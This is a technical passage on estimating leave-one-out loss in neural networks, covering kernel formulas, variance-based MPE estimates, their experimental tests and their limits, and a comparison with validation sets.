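Suppose we draw $N$ examples independently from the same source. Removing one leaves $N-1$ training examples and one example that the retrained network has never seen. We would be in the same position if we had drawn $N-1$ training examples and then one test example. The loss on the removed example therefore has the same expected value as the held-out loss after training on $N-1$ examples, and so does the average over all removals:

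$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta_*^{\setminus i})\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{held-out loss after training on } N-1 \text{ examples}\big]$$

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, state this result for any architecture, loss or optimiser. The result also covers removing larger parts of the data. Five-fold cross-validation trains five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and estimates the held-out loss after training on 80% of the examples.

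We can check the equation in the model whose single weight is the mean of its training labels. If the labels have variance $\sigma^2$ and there are four of them, the expected losses are:

| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Training loss | $0.375\,\sigma^2$ |
| First-order estimate of the LOO loss | $0.586\,\sigma^2$ |
| Exact LOO loss | $0.667\,\sigma^2$ |
| Held-out loss after training on three labels | $0.667\,\sigma^2$ |
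| Held-out loss after training on four labels | $0.625\,\sigma^2$ |

The exact leave-one-out loss slightly overestimates the loss on unseen data for the model trained on all four labels. With thousands of examples, the difference would be negligible.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a particular dataset. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns that the individual losses can be unstable and that any two of the training sets differ by only two observations. A large number of retrainings therefore doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The overlap between training sets also makes the error hard to measure, because the usual standard error assumes independent losses.

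### Copies and changed data

The argument fails if the removed example isn't new to the network. Suppose every photograph in a training set appears twice, both copies have the same random label from ten classes, and the network has memorised them all. After we remove one copy, the network still predicts its label correctly because the other copy remains in the training set. The LOO accuracy is close to 100%, but the accuracy on new photographs is 10%.

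The remedy is to remove related examples together, such as all scans of one patient. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) calls this group cross-validation. This is harder to do with influence scores, because removing several copies can have a far larger effect than the sum of their single effects. Repeated text would cause the same problem in language models. Data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted or mirrored versions of each image, would also cause it unless we removed those versions too. Nickl and colleagues avoided this by training without augmentation.

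The LOO loss also does not estimate the loss on data from a different source. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the LOO loss on the old scans stays the same no matter how badly the network performs on scans from the new scanner.

### A formula for very wide networks

If an idealised, infinitely wide network is trained by gradient descent on squared error, we can compute its exact LOO loss without retraining. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel. For these networks, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on the two inputs, and is known as the neural tangent kernel.

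Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and $y$ the list of labels. With regularisation strength $\lambda$, the predictions on the training data are $Ay$, where $A = K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The diagonal entry $A_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$. As in ridge regression, dividing an example's residual (its label minus its prediction) by one minus its leverage gives the residual that example would have if the model were trained without it.

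Without a regulariser, a model with an invertible $K$ passes through every training label. All residuals are then 0 and all leverages are 1, so the formula gives 0/0. But $I - A = \lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so a factor of $\lambda$ cancels before we take the limit:

$$y_i - f_i(\theta_*^{\setminus i}) = \frac{\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y\big]_i}{\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ii}} \;\xrightarrow{\;\lambda\to 0\;}\; \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

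To check this on two points, let each have similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, with labels 3 and 1. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}y = \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ gives residuals of 2.5 and −0.5. Refitting without each point gives the same values. Without the point labelled 3, the remaining point predicts $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for it, leaving a residual of 2.5. Without the other point, the prediction is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ and the residual is −0.5. The training loss is zero, but the LOO loss is 1.625.

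The formula requires inverting one matrix. With 20,000 images the matrix has 400 million entries, which is manageable, but with ImageNet's 1.28 million images it would have 1.6 trillion.

### How well the kernel formula tracks held-out loss

Bachmann and colleagues applied the formula to infinitely wide five-layer networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. The leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to those on held-out data with only about 500 training images, and very close with 20,000.

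They then replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The LOO loss again matched the held-out loss almost perfectly, but only because they scored each removed image against its original label, and their test labels were also clean. Suppose half the labels are random and a model predicts every original label correctly. Its accuracy on clean test data is 100%, but it agrees with only 55% of the noisy labels. Someone who doesn't know which labels are wrong can score the model only against the noisy labels, and so can estimate its performance only on equally noisy data.

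The formula also reproduces double descent. As a model grows, its held-out loss often rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training label, then falls again. Bachmann and colleagues varied the width of a network with one hidden layer of fixed random features, training only the output layer on 5,000 MNIST images. The leave-one-out loss and the held-out loss both peaked at a width of about 5,000.

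They also prove that the peak grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. At the peak, the formula divides by the squared entries of a unit vector. A unit vector with thousands of entries almost always has some close to zero, and these make the result very large. The proof assumes that the kernel's eigenvectors point in random directions, but nothing about how the labels relate to the inputs. In an experiment with completely random labels, both losses still peaked, although accuracy never rose above guessing.

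The most realistic test used standard image networks trained on ImageNet. Bachmann and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and repeated the test with untrained networks:

| Network | Held-out accuracy, pre-trained | LOO accuracy, pre-trained | Held-out accuracy, random features | LOO accuracy, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
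| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The largest gap is less than two percentage points. The earlier layers were not trained on the CIFAR-10 images, so removing an image from the last layer's training data removed all of its influence. If the earlier layers had also been trained on those images, the formula would leave out the images' influence on those layers, and its estimates would probably be too optimistic.

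All of these models are linear in the weights that training adjusts. An ordinary network of finite width also changes its internal features during training, which the fixed kernel can't represent.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens to a related estimate in ordinary networks. The criterion predicts the gap between training loss and held-out loss from $\mathrm{Tr}(\bar H^{-1}C)$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $C$ is the average product of each example's gradient with itself. Its link to the LOO loss is direct, because averaging the influence function's estimates of the self-effects gives

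$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\bar H^{-1}C)$$

They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets. The criterion correlated well with the measured gap when the networks were close to the kernel regime, in which the kernel hardly changes during training. Outside this regime the correlation disappeared. The result doesn't cover every LOO estimate, and the calculations used approximate matrices because exact ones would need nearly 200 terabytes even for a small ResNet-8. But this is the largest test of this kind of estimate, and it suggests that good results for kernels may not carry over to networks that learn new features.

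### Shifting every output by error times variance

The MPE estimate applies to ordinary networks and to any step of training. It uses the product of prediction variance and prediction error, $v_ie_i$, which approximates the change in an example's output when we remove that example:

$$\text{LOO loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\big(f_i + v_ie_i\big)$$

Here $\ell_i(\cdot)$ is the loss as a function of the output. For each training example, we compute the output, shift it by $v_ie_i$, and evaluate the ordinary loss at the shifted output.

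Suppose a network has a logit (the output before conversion to a probability) of 2 for an example with label 1. The predicted probability is 0.881, so the error is −0.119. If the variance is 4, removing the example shifts the logit by an estimated 4 × −0.119 = −0.48, to 1.52. The loss on the example rises from 0.127 to 0.197.

This is still a first-order shift and leaves out the correction for leverage. In logistic regression, the leverage of this example would be $0.881 \times 0.119 \times 4 = 0.42$. The Newton step would divide the shift by 0.58, which gives a logit of 1.18 and a loss of 0.268. The MPE estimate gives half the increase in loss that the Newton step does. The two estimates nearly agree for examples with low leverage.

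### Regulariser strength, missing classes and training curves

Nickl and colleagues first used the estimate to choose the strength of a regulariser. The training loss is unsuitable for this because it usually favours the weakest regulariser. They trained a new network at each of 96 strengths on MNIST, 96 on Fashion-MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, then computed the variances with K-FAC. The estimated leave-one-out loss and the held-out loss formed almost identical curves on all three datasets.

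This is the strongest of their results on held-out loss, because the estimate matched both the level and the shape of the curves. But they smoothed the curves by averaging over three or five neighbouring strengths, so someone who trains a single network at each of a few strengths would see more noise.

In another experiment, they removed an entire class from Fashion-MNIST or MNIST, continued training from the old weights, and compared the loss on a test set with the estimated loss on the removed class. On Fashion-MNIST, removing shirts or pullovers had the largest effects and removing bags or trousers had the smallest, both in the estimates and after retraining.

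The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate shifted each image's output only by its own $v_ie_i$ to save computation, as if only that image were missing, but the experiment removed thousands of similar images. The two axes of the comparison also show different quantities, the loss on the removed class and the loss on the test set. The result therefore supports using the estimate to rank the ten classes, but not to predict how much the loss would rise. Shirts are hard to tell from other tops, so ranking the classes by ordinary training loss might have worked equally well.

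The last experiments followed networks during training. With the iBLR optimiser, which learns a variance for every weight, the estimated LOO loss stayed close to the held-out loss for small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for two larger ones on CIFAR-10. For networks trained with SGD, estimates from the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix worked poorly, while estimates from K-FAC were better but not as good as those from iBLR.

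These comparisons changed the trained network as well as the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture reached 81.0% test accuracy with iBLR and about 75% with SGD, so the held-out losses to be predicted also differed. The poorer match under SGD may be due partly to the network, not only to the variances.

### IVON on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues repeated the tracking experiment at a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, once with IVON and once with AdamW, and both networks reached about 75% accuracy. IVON's estimate closely followed the loss on the test set throughout training, while AdamW's estimate fell toward zero. They found a similar difference for two ResNets on CIFAR-10, where estimates for SGD also did worse than IVON's.

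A shift of $v_ie_i$ never moves an output closer to its label, so the estimate can't be lower than the training loss. Because the estimate for the AdamW network fell close to zero, the network's training loss must have been close to zero too. The shifts were too small to account for the gap between training loss and test loss.

The scale of the variances may be part of the reason. AdamW has no posterior, so Shen and colleagues constructed its variances as $1/\big(N(\sqrt{h}+\delta)\big)$, where $h$ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. If $\delta$ is the reported weight decay of 0.1, no variance can exceed $10/N$, whereas IVON's variances started at about $124/N$. For SGD on CIFAR-10, the constructed variances were about $1/N$, while IVON's started at about $10/N$. A fairer comparison would have tuned the scale for all three optimisers.

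### A setting chosen with held-out data

The scale of the iBLR and IVON estimates depends on $h_0$, the starting value of the curvature estimate. Both groups chose $h_0$ from three or four values, partly by how well the resulting estimate predicted held-out performance. Shen and colleagues also required competitive accuracy. The estimates were therefore tuned with held-out data, although their main attraction is that they don't need it.

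The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the variance is inversely proportional to $h_0$, as it roughly is if the curvature estimate has moved little from its starting value. For the example with logit 2 and label 1, the estimated losses are:

| $h_0$ relative to the original | Variance | Shifted logit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.4 | 1.95 | 0.133 |
| Unchanged | 4 | 1.52 | 0.197 |
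| One tenth | 40 | −2.77 | 2.83 |

Choosing $h_0$ from a list of three or four values can't make an entire training curve match, so the agreement in shape is better evidence than the agreement in level. Nickl and colleagues settled on 0.1 for three small networks, 0.05 for a larger one and 0.01 for ResNet-20. Using 0.1 for ResNet-20 would have made its initial variances roughly ten times smaller. A stricter test would be to choose $h_0$ on one group of networks and then use the same value to predict the held-out loss of others.

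The experiment on regulariser strength is not open to this objection, because it used K-FAC, which has no $h_0$.

### When the network fits its data perfectly

A close fit causes a different problem because the first-order shift tends to vanish along with the prediction error, while the exact LOO error doesn't have to shrink. The same problem arose for linear models with more weights than examples. The table gives the residuals for the point labelled 3 in the two-point kernel model as we weaken the regulariser.

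| Regulariser $\lambda$ | Training residual | Leverage | LOO residual, first-order | LOO residual, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 2.15 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.99 | 0.065 | 2.50 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 |

The first-order estimate can at most double the residual, because the leverage never exceeds 1. Dividing the residual by one minus the leverage would give the exact leave-one-out residual here, because the loss is a squared error and the kernel is fixed.

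With cross-entropy, that correction may not help. Suppose a network has memorised an image with label 1 and gives it a logit of 10. The error is −0.000045, so even with a variance of 100, the estimated shift in the logit is only −0.0045. The leverage is only 0.0045, because the loss is almost flat at such a confident prediction. If retraining without the image would give a logit of −3, the true loss would be 3.05, but the estimated loss stays near 0.00005 with or without the correction.

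Nickl and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST with AdamW. The K-FAC estimate got worse as the network overfitted. They still consider it useful for deciding when to stop training because its trend matched that of the held-out loss, though matching the trend is a weaker result than predicting the loss itself.

The estimates worked for two networks in the removal experiments that classified 99.9% of their training images correctly, probably because a correct classification can still have a sizeable error. An image with a predicted probability of 0.8 for the right class, for example, has an error of −0.2. Both networks were strongly regularised, which keeps many predictions from becoming more confident than that. The published successes may therefore be little evidence that the estimates work for networks trained until their loss is almost zero.

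### Why an average can work when single predictions fail

In tests against retraining, influence functions often predicted cross-effects badly. The same kind of calculation can still predict the held-out loss. The most direct explanation is that the LOO loss depends only on self-effects, which Nickl and colleagues estimated fairly well.

Averaging may also remove much of the error, although no experiment described here measured how much. If the estimated self-effects of 50,000 images had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.002. Averaging would not remove errors that all examples share. For example, if every variance is half as large as it should be, the average is too low, so the choice of $h_0$ matters a lot.

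An accurate average is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Shuffling the estimated self-effects among the images would assign nearly every score to the wrong image without changing the average.

Early in training, the training loss and the held-out loss usually fall together, so any estimate close to the training loss will also be close to the held-out loss. A match is more informative once the two losses separate. Naganuma and colleagues made a harder comparison by correlating their estimate with the gap between the two losses.

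### Using the idea within a single batch

Litman and Guo use leave-one-out reasoning to change the training itself. For a batch of $b$ examples, they consider taking a small step with all but one of them and measuring how much the loss on the remaining example falls. Averaged over the batch, the improvement from updating a particular weight is proportional to

$$\mu^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the examples' gradients for that weight. Their basic rule updates the weight only if this quantity is positive.

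Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients of 3 and −1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the quantity is −3. A step that lowers the loss on either example would raise it on the other, and the rule does not update the weight. Ordinary gradient descent would update it using the mean gradient.

A small transformer trained with a version of this rule to learn division modulo 97 reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW. This suggests that the leave-one-out signal contains useful information about unseen data, but it doesn't test whether an estimated leave-one-out loss is accurate. The theory also assumes that the current batch is independent of previous training, which is no longer true after the first epoch because the network has already learned from the same examples.

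### Compared with a validation set

The simplest alternative is to set aside some data, train on the rest and measure the loss on the held-out data. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, a validation set of 5,000 examples gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.014. This estimate remains valid when the network fits its training data perfectly, and it requires no gradients or variances.

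| Method | Training runs | Share of data used in each run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set of 10% | 1 | 90% | Noisy if the dataset is small |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 80% | Five times the training |
| Exact LOO | $N$ | All but one example | Too expensive for deep networks |
| MPE estimate | 1 | 100% | Too low when the fit is very close; scale may need tuning |

Copies of training examples mislead all four methods unless we keep the copies together. Selection can also bias all four. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, points out that the validation loss of a chosen model is biased if we used that loss to choose it. Suppose two regulariser strengths both have a true held-out loss of 0.50, and our estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lower of the two estimates will average about 0.489.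 An LOO estimate that we use to choose a regulariser has the same bias, so we still need untouched data to report final performance.

The case for leave-one-out estimates is strongest when examples are scarce. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared cross-validation with a single validation set for choosing training settings. On medical images, cross-validation predicted later test performance more accurately, though its advantage shrank as the datasets grew. The experiment retrained the networks for each part left out, so it is evidence for reusing all the data, but not for the approximations that avoid retraining.

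Neither Nickl and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compared their estimates with a small validation set on the same task. Such a comparison would need to count the data used to choose $h_0$ as data the LOO estimates require. For a dataset as large as ImageNet, 1% of the images makes a validation set of more than 12,000, so an LOO estimate would have to be very accurate to be worth the extra work.
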